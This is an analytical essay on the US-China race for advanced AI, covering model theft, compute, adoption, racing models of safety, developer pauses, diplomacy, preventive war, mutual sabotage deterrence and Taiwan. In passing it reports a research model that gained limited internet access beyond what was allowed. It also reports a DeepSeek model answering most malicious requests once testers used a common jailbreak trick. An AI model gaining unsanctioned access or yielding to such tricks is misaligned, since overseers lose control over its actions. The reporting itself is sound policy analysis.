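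Stealing a model does not remove the need for chips. A thief with 500,000 H100e could still run only 62,500 copies in the first toy example. The stolen model would also start to become outdated. In the second toy example, a theft would close the gap, but without further copying the gap would return to six months after ten months. A rival could therefore stay close behind by stealing every new generation of models, but would soon fall back after a single theft.

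Better security would make theft harder, and Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the law should require it. But the AI Futures Project warns that many researchers would quit if a government moved them to an isolated military base and banned their phones. The United States could probably slow copying a good deal, but stopping it completely might slow its own research too.

### Would better AI bring military and economic power?

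Amodei expects powerful AI to become the main source of both. He writes that a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research and intelligence. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

China's measured lag is two to eight months, far short of three years, and even Anthropic's most favourable scenario puts it at 12 to 24 months. Amodei's comparison therefore depends on research speeding up. At ten times today's pace, three years of progress would take less than four months.

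The best evidence that a short lead can matter comes from hacking. Anthropic says the AI model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in its first weeks of use. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their 2025 monthly average. A country that gets such a model first can repair its own systems or break into other countries' systems before those countries are ready. Chan and colleagues think a state could use AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, which might tempt its rivals to act first.

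Most military equipment takes longer to deploy than software, which can be used almost immediately. Factories have to build drones, and armed forces have to test new weapons and train people to use them. Anthropic expects governments to field new AI abilities such as autonomous targeting "in weeks, not years". This seems plausible when the equipment already exists and needs only new software, but much less so when a country has to build it.

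Economic gains could be slow too. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI would have to wait for physical experiments, supplies of special materials and regulators. Amodei says that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and that a flood of AI-designed drugs could overwhelm the process.

### China's strength in using AI

China could also get more out of weaker models. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that the United States would have a decisive advantage if compute and the race to human-level AI were all that mattered. But he thinks Chinese policymakers are more interested in the races to make AI efficient, get people to use it, and put it into machines.

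China is doing well in open AI models, robotics and new power capacity. Its open models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb's customer-service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that China also leads the United States in industrial robot installations. China added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, most of it solar and wind.

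The United States has advantages here as well. Kyle Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving cars and says American companies make some of the best AI models for robots. But he doubts these companies can manufacture robots on the same scale as Chinese companies.

Anthropic accepts that faster adoption could outweigh the disadvantage of having worse models. How likely this is depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress stays near its present rate, a country that puts a slightly older model into thousands of factories could gain more than one that uses the best model in a few. If research speeds up tenfold, a delay of a few months could leave those factories as far behind as a delay of years would today. Even then, a country that already had the robots and factories could benefit quickly once it obtained better software.

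### How long would the lead last?

The published scenarios agree that chips favour the United States, but they predict very different leads.

| Scenario | American lead | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's unipolar world | No figure; temporary at first, perhaps lasting | China fails to get millions of chips |
| Anthropic's first 2028 scenario | 12 to 24 months, and growing | Tighter export controls, less distillation, faster adoption |
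| AI Futures Project, *Why America Wins* | 3 to 6 months through 2028 | Export controls stay leaky, and China concentrates its chips |

In Anthropic's scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American AI becomes the basis of the world economy, and Chinese companies sell theirs only to a small group of autocracies. More countries side with the United States because it has the best AI, which gives American companies a larger market. The lead also deters aggression and gives the United States more influence over China.

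The second toy example gives the low end of Anthropic's range if the United States halves the rate of copying, from 10% of the gap a month to 5%. To reach the high end, the United States would have to stop most copying.

*Why America Wins* assumes that the United States has 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a fivefold difference. China then puts two thirds of its chips into a single national project, which gives that project 10% of the world's compute. The largest American company has 15% to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. Under the assumptions of the second toy example, that advantage would widen the gap by just two to three months a year.

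The forecast was that China would begin concentrating its chips in 2026, but there is little sign of this so far. China's largest known sites hold little more than 100,000 H100e each, and its share of the world's compute is probably closer to 10%, including rented and smuggled chips. The forecast may therefore have overestimated China's compute. But the measured lag is still close to the predicted three to six months, which suggests that copying has offset some of China's shortage.

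The AI Futures Project thinks enforcing export controls would make the largest difference after 2027. With weak controls, it expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, it expects a strong lead until 2035 or later. In both forecasts, the group assumes that AI research accelerates sharply in 2027 or 2028. If that happens in the 2030s instead, the group thinks China will be in a strong position, because China may by then be able to make many more of its own chips.

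### Who would control American AI?

A lasting American lead could also concentrate power inside the United States. If faster AI research can make a small national lead permanent, it could do the same for one company's lead over its American rivals. The blogger Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them.

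Chan and colleagues argue that courts, legislatures and competing companies can limit each other only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A small group with secret access to the best AI might use it to manipulate important officials. Rulers also need many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A government that automated much of this work would need fewer people to cooperate.

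Amodei shares this concern. He worries that a fully automated drone army would obey illegal orders that human soldiers might refuse, and that AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from data that companies already sell. He compares the danger from companies to the danger the East India Company posed, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of the most powerful AI.

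He proposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and legal controls on their use abroad, such as a court or review panel that could switch them off. He would also give people facing government action a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's. These protections would take time to pass and put into practice, and a company or government with a large lead would have reasons to resist them.

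A narrower lead might be safer in this respect. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI to other companies and countries could help preserve checks on power. 404 Media, an American technology news site, responded to Amodei's original essay by arguing that the world has choices besides an American "AI dystopia" and a Chinese one.

### What would other countries gain or lose?

US allies could gain a lot. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking machines, deny them to rivals, defend each other with AI, and work together to approve new drugs faster. He hopes other countries will join as the benefits of membership and the drawbacks of staying out grow.

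Some allies would have bargaining power. The United States depends on Taiwan for its most advanced chips, on the Netherlands for the machines that print them, and on South Korea for much of their memory. Supporting American controls would require these countries' companies to give up sales to China, and in return the countries could ask for guaranteed access to the best models.

Most countries have much less to offer. The AI Futures Project estimated that everyone outside the United States and China had only about 10% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024. If American companies had by far the best AI, other countries would depend on them and on Washington for access to it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview has already shown how this could work.

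Other countries could still gain much from American medicines, scientific discoveries and cheaper services. Amodei says he wants to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, and that everyone, including people in China, should share the other benefits. Critics doubt that AI's military benefits can be separated from the rest so easily. The Decoder calls his coalition "Cold War logic in AI clothing", and China's Global Times accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

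Other countries would also have fewer alternatives to American models if Chinese developers fell far behind. Companies from Japan to Africa now build products on free Chinese models, which they can adapt and run on their own computers. Most of the best American models are available only through paid services. A country that uses them can lose access if the company or the US government decides to withdraw it, but it can keep running a model it has already downloaded. Kyle Chan suggests that the United States pay or otherwise encourage its companies to release more open models, which would let other countries benefit from the American lead without depending as much on American permission.

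## What would follow if both countries had them?

China has the equivalent of 4 to 6 million H100s and models only months behind the best American ones, so some effects of a bipolar world should already be visible. Amodei expected such a world to favour China's armed forces and make AI developers less careful. China's factories give the military prediction some support, though he offered no evidence that China's armed forces would adopt AI faster than America's. The safety prediction is easier to defend, but a lead over China may not make American companies careful if they are also racing each other.

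### Would China pull ahead from parity?

Amodei wrote that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Together with its industrial base and "military-strategic advantages", which he did not explain, this could give China a commanding lead.

The point about industry is the most convincing. If both countries have equally good software for drones, the one that can build more drones gains more from it. China already installs more industrial robots than the United States. It is short of advanced chips, but a drone needs far less computing power than a data centre.

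Private AI investment is currently far larger in the United States than in China. But Amodei's claim was about what China could direct to its armed forces, and Beijing can overrule its companies, as it did in 2026 when it kept out most of the H200s they wanted to buy. There is little sign, however, that it has gathered the country's chips into a national project.

Some evidence suggests that China's armed forces already use AI. Anthropic says they buy commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the forces want AI to speed up decisions so they can act before an opponent does. Neither source covers how widely Chinese forces use these systems or compares them with American ones, so it is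 still a guess that China would adopt military AI faster than the US.

If China had equally capable models but fewer chips than the United States, it could run fewer copies of them to plan operations or design weapons. It could probably match the United States sooner in drones, which can run small models on board, than in military research.

### Anthropic's second scenario

The second scenario in Anthropic's 2028 paper is a bipolar world in which the United States leaves the gaps in its export controls open and sells China more chips. Chinese developers keep using distillation, foreign data centres and American AI tools, and stay only a few months behind. The paper's introduction instead describes them overtaking America.

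In this scenario, China makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers break into important infrastructure in most countries, and democracies get no security benefit from having developed AI first. Huawei and Alibaba also build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries. They use older chips and cheaper models that are good enough for many customers, which gives Beijing influence over those markets.

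The short lag in models already exists, but the export boom looks less likely. In the scenario, China can export its own chips because American ones meet much of Chinese demand. In 2026, Chinese companies were short of chips, and unless the shortage eases, Huawei will probably have few to export by 2028.

Anthropic wrote the paper to argue for tighter controls. Neither of its scenarios considers whether two close rivals might restrain each other.

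### Why a close race could be less safe

Anthropic argues that if Chinese and American developers are evenly matched, both will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Governments may also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei said in his ChinaTalk interview that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend perhaps six months of that lead making its own AI safe.

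Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful, noting that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures do not show that competition caused the difference, since American companies were in the same race and had stronger safeguards.

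*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition could lead AI teams to take fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

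A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the other's by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. Winning is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works.
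3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
4. The follower has no reason to compete if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
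| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the third row, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win at a safety level of 0.6 is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by competing. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, the follower would compete, because winning would be worth almost 0.4 and losing only 0.35.

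Some American officials talk as if enmity were close to 1. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). When enmity is that high, the leader's safety is no greater than its lead.

In the model, knowing more about a rival can also raise the chance of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, that chance is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and 67% if both teams know both.

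### What the race model leaves out

The numbers are not forecasts. Δ has no unit, so a lead of two or eight months can't be converted into a value of Δ. In the model, a leader at exact parity takes no precautions if there is any enmity. This is clearly too extreme, because real developers keep testing their AI systems even when rivals are close.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team knows a capability either exactly or not at all, so no team in their model works from a rough estimate of a rival's strength. They also assume that all teams have the same level of enmity and that the race doesn't change over time. Only the winner's safety matters in their model, and the most capable team always wins if safety levels are equal.

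In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced that certain victory with a probability. The probability depends on each side's capability minus its safety level, and on *m*, which measures how decisive a small lead is. A side that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 10. Races with a higher *m* are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to bring victory.

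They also found that when rivals learn where they stand, they may compete less if they are far apart or give up safety to win if they are close. Sharing information reduces the overall risk unless the race is very decisive. The race is also more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster, since each side's caution puts only itself at a disadvantage but benefits everyone.

It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race's decisiveness, *m*, to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, and larger training runs have predictably produced better AI models. But Grok 4 scored only slightly higher than Kimi K2 Thinking despite using far more compute, so computing power alone may not decide who wins.

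Another model suggests that a bigger lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related result from Stafford's earlier work, in which a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If China's leaders thought defeat intolerable, a large American lead might therefore make Chinese developers take more risks, even if American developers became more careful.

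### Do developers spend a lead on caution?

Amodei argues for a lead on the assumption that American companies would use some of it to slow down. A few did so in 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He also says no incident prompted the delay.

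Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the finished model is also six weeks late, Anthropic will have used between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, close to the proportion he suggested in 2025, six months out of two years.

But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, says outsiders cannot check the delay because they never saw the original schedule. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the documents for its stock-market listing in October, and kept releasing new models. Another delay may have hurt Anthropic more. Amodei said the company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

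OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. Both cases show that companies can stop even with rivals close behind, but they are weaker evidence that companies choose to use a lead to be more cautious, because OpenAI was reacting to a problem each time.

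One company's delay does little to slow the whole industry. Lifland and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They expected those capabilities to arrive about two months later if all developers followed the waiting period that Amodei has proposed.

An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. In the race model, Δ is the gap between the two leading teams, so a large national lead over China would not make the winner safer if two American developers were tied. Amodei pointed out in the ChinaTalk interview that one law can bind all the American companies, while nothing comparable can bind the United States and China. A national lead is therefore much more likely to make American developers more cautious if Congress requires them to be.

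Lifland doubts that even this would be enough. He and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead is much shorter than that. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

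### Could parity make an agreement easier?

There is also a case for parity. If the two countries are about equally strong, neither can expect an easy victory, and neither has to fear that its rival will soon pull permanently ahead. Both may be more willing to accept limits, because a country far behind may refuse a deal that keeps it there, and one sure of winning has little reason to slow down.

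Recent diplomacy partly fits this. When the two governments discussed AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials made the lifting of US chip controls a condition for progress, according to former American officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). They did not set that condition in September 2026. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks this is because Beijing has become more confident in its own chips. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

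Anthropic thinks the opposite, that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, because it would have more influence. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied deals in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares others. They found that when the rewards for winning are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is within a certain range.

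The history of nuclear arms control offers only limited support for the idea that parity leads to agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But they had set up a hotline in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 probably did more to prompt the hotline than the balance of forces did. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 even though the two arsenals were similar in size.

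Nuclear deterrence also does not require parity. A country needs only enough weapons that it could still strike back after an attack, and it is not clear what the equivalent would be for AI. An advantage in hacking might be most useful to whichever side acts first.

AI would also be harder to limit by treaty than missiles. The same models serve civilian and military purposes, and cheating is difficult to detect, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Governments may refuse to give up military advantages whose size they do not yet know. The article compares the current talks to the Cold War hotline and the 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, which aimed to prevent accidents and misunderstandings without limiting either side's forces.

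### What has come of the US-China talks?

Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The agreement has no enforcement or verification and does not limit what either country can build.

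Before the two sides met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The talks produced less than that. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the governments had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other about serious incidents, but its scope and operation were still unclear. Trump said he and Xi thought minimal safeguards would be good. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions.

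Bessent announced the most specific result the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. It resembles a 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but covers far more situations. Neither government has said what counts as a major operation, or whether it would be enough for a commander to simply approve an AI system's recommendation.

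An incident channel could still help prevent a serious mistake by giving the two governments a quick way to check intelligence reports with each other. According to War on the Rocks, a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the US and China in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran.

The channel may be less useful for accidents inside AI companies, because the governments may not hear about them. No federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026). The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share oversight of AI, and some lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.

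## Could a lasting gap lead to retaliation or war?

A war over an American lead in AI is unlikely while the lead is only a few months and both countries have nuclear weapons. The risk would rise if Chinese leaders expected a large and lasting loss of power, or if American leaders wanted to protect a lead they thought they would soon lose. So far China has responded to US technology controls with trade measures, above all limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products from smartphones to fighter jets. A truce has suspended the most serious measures until 10 January 2027.

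### Why a weakening state might attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful deal would usually leave both better off. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described several reasons why states may still fail to reach one, including the commitment problem. A state that expects to become weaker knows its rival will be able to demand more later. The rival can promise restraint, but no higher authority can make it keep the promise. The weakening state may then prefer to fight while its chances are better.

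*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed how large the shift in power has to be to cause war. In the simplest version of the model, two states dispute a territory. The winner of a war takes all of it, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of its value. The rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ.

Suppose China has a 50% chance of winning a war today and expects an American AI lead to cut that to 20%, a drop (Δ) of 0.3. Suppose also that war would destroy 10% of what is at stake.

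1. If China fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 90%, or 0.45.
2. If China waits, the United States will have an 80% chance of winning, and war will be worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to it.
3. The United States will then accept no deal worth less than 0.72, which leaves China at most 0.28.
4. Since 0.45 is more than 0.28, China fights now.

If war would destroy 30% instead, fighting now is worth 0.35 to China and waiting is worth up to 0.44, so China keeps the peace. In general, the weakening state fights if its loss from the shift in power, Δ(1 − *d*), is greater than *d*, the share that war would destroy.

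| Share of the value that war destroys | Smallest shift in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 43 points |
| 50% or more | No shift is large enough |

The formula assumes that the shift comes all at once and that both states care about the future almost as much as the present. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

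### Would an AI lead shift power that much?

Fearon himself argues, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons would need thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic way to test them together. The rival could also make such a strike harder at much lower cost, for example by adding decoys. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard for the United States to invade.

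In Powell's terms, nuclear weapons make *d* very large and keep Δ small in any war over a country's survival. Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely even if AI makes a first strike more likely to succeed. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. He also accepts that AI could help a country take less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in a war over Taiwan.

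However, leaders may act on a mistaken belief. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. RAND, an American research organisation, ran exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of human-level AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to get it would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action. The newsletter Import AI points out that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI could become might therefore make an attack more likely.

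Chinese leaders may not hold this belief. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. But IAPS also expects Chinese intelligence agencies to follow American progress closely, so these doubts may not last if the models do become superintelligent.

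Secrecy could also raise the risk of war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that preventive wars happen only when there is uncertainty about a military build-up. If a rival can see the build-up from the start, it can deter it by threatening war early. American data centres are visible, and China has not threatened war to stop them. Its leaders probably do not think the chips alone are worth fighting over. A secret breakthrough in AI research would be harder for a rival to judge.

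For China to attack over AI, its leaders would have to believe that the American lead would be decisive and lasting, that an attack could stop it, and that war would harm China less than waiting. The evidence for the first belief is currently weak, since Chinese models trail American ones by about two to eight months and China's chip stock is growing. If AI began to speed up research tenfold, Chinese leaders could quickly reach a different conclusion.

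The country in front might also attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in all of them, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. This fits Powell's logic, because a leader whose rival is catching up is also losing power. If the United States had such AI first and expected China to match it within months, Washington would have the stronger motive to strike.

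### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state risks much less by sabotage than by war, so it might resort to sabotage over a much smaller shift in power. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project before it produces a superintelligence that could dominate everyone else. If each state knows the other will do this, neither has much reason to try to build one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

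Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on the threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says MAIM can therefore work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. It recommends that governments make the threat more predictable by agreeing on a series of gradually stronger responses, discussing which projects are unacceptable, and letting each other verify what their data centres are doing.

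MAIM would also ease the commitment problem. An American promise not to exploit a lead is hard to believe, but China might feel safer if it could see American projects and stop them.

#### Can states see each other's progress?

Chips and data centres are fairly easy to observe, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they are an unreliable guide to progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. A government could also overestimate a rival's progress, for example by seeing it stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and concluding that superintelligence was near.

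A false alarm about a rival's progress could start a needless conflict, while missing a real sign could let the rival win. If both governments fear acting too late, each has a reason to act on poor evidence before the other does. Spying to measure a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its technology.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but the inspections would need tools and agreements that do not exist yet. The United States and China have not even agreed on how to notify each other about AI incidents.

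#### Where is the red line?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the thresholds for sabotage are unclear and impossible to monitor. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that nuclear deterrence had much clearer thresholds.

Hendrycks and Khoja name a threshold, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large group of AI systems designs the next generation without human involvement. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. When a critic objected that a recursion might be over within days or weeks, they answered that in most forecasts it takes months to years.

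Companies are approaching this threshold gradually. By August 2026, Anthropic's AI was already doing about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. It is hard to say what share would justify sabotage, and an outsider would struggle to measure it.

#### Would sabotage escalate?

Sabotage could lead to war. If it destroyed only 2% of what is at stake but had a one-in-five chance of starting a war that destroyed 90%, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 90%, or about 20%. A state would then need to fear a shift in power of about 24 percentage points before sabotage made sense, compared with two points if there were no risk of war. This calculation assumes that sabotage would settle the dispute, as war does in Powell's model. Sabotage might only delay the rival's project, which would make it less attractive.

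*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race but warns that deterrence becomes more dangerous as projects become more secure, because if quieter interference stopped working, only military strikes would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. American companies are nevertheless strengthening their security. Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model partly to protect it from theft, and such protection would probably also make sabotage harder.

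Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose its project whether it gave it up or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming methods. That would slow a race, which is a much weaker result than preventing one.

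Several RAND researchers prefer to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on withstanding whatever a rival's AI can do. If leading in AI gave a country less power over others, countries would have less reason to fight over the lead.

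### Does denying China chips make Taiwan less safe?

Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force.

Chip controls weaken one reason for China not to attack or blockade Taiwan. If Chinese companies could freely buy the best chips from TSMC, a war that stopped its factories would cut off their supply. They have less to lose when the controls already limit what they can buy. A blockade would also stop most new chips from reaching American companies, which Chinese leaders might see as a benefit if they thought the American lead was becoming decisive.

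But China would still lose a great deal. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through the two economies using tables of what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a disruption in Taiwan and a wider separation of the two countries' supply chains. The estimate covers chips for the whole economy, so it does not show which country's AI developers would suffer more.

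China's AI developers would suffer too. By the estimates for 2026, a little over half of the computing power Chinese companies gained came from smuggled, rented or licensed foreign chips, most of which TSMC made. Seizing TSMC's factories would probably not replace this supply, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and technical support.

A blockade would also be a slow way to end an American lead. American companies own chips equivalent to perhaps 35 million H100s, while Chinese companies own, rent or smuggle the equivalent of 4 to 6 million. Even if American companies received no more chips, Chinese factories adding the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s a year would take about 20 years to close a gap of 30 million. The gap would close faster as older American chips wore out, but it would still take years.

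The history of the controls does not show that they caused the military pressure on Taiwan. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* argues that American chip policy and tension over the island reinforce each other. But the large Chinese exercises it describes, which simulated a blockade after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, took place in August 2022, two months before the first broad US controls on AI chips. China's "Justice Mission 2025" exercise again simulated blockades of Taiwan's main ports, according to Voronoi.

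China's claim to Taiwan is much older than its interest in AI chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China's leaders could start a conflict for unrelated reasons before they pay serious attention to advanced AI. Denying China chips probably makes an attack slightly more attractive because China would have less to lose. It may also make an attack harder if it slows China's military use of AI. Both effects are likely to be small compared with the risk of fighting the United States and the damage to China's trade.

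### Could the United States run short instead?

Amodei's two outcomes don't include a crisis in which American companies lose most of their supply. Nvidia will make chips equal to about 23 million H100s in 2026, and Chinese factories about 1.1 million. If a disruption in Taiwan cut Nvidia's production to a tenth, Nvidia would make the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s a year, only twice as much as China. China's share of their combined production would rise from about 5% to about a third. This is a rough illustration, since Nvidia might keep more or less than a tenth.

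If Taiwan's output stopped, Chinese chipmaking would be much more valuable. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that China could then gain tremendous influence if Chinese companies accounted for a large share of the remaining output. American developers would keep their existing chips but could no longer quadruple their computing power in a year. Chinese developers would probably catch up further by copying, while the American advantage in running many instances of a model would last longer.

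To reduce this risk, the Trump administration wants American factories to supply 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. Taiwan has called moving that much capacity impossible. If production moves, a blockade of Taiwan would hurt the United States less, but some in Taiwan fear that the United States would also have less reason to defend the island.

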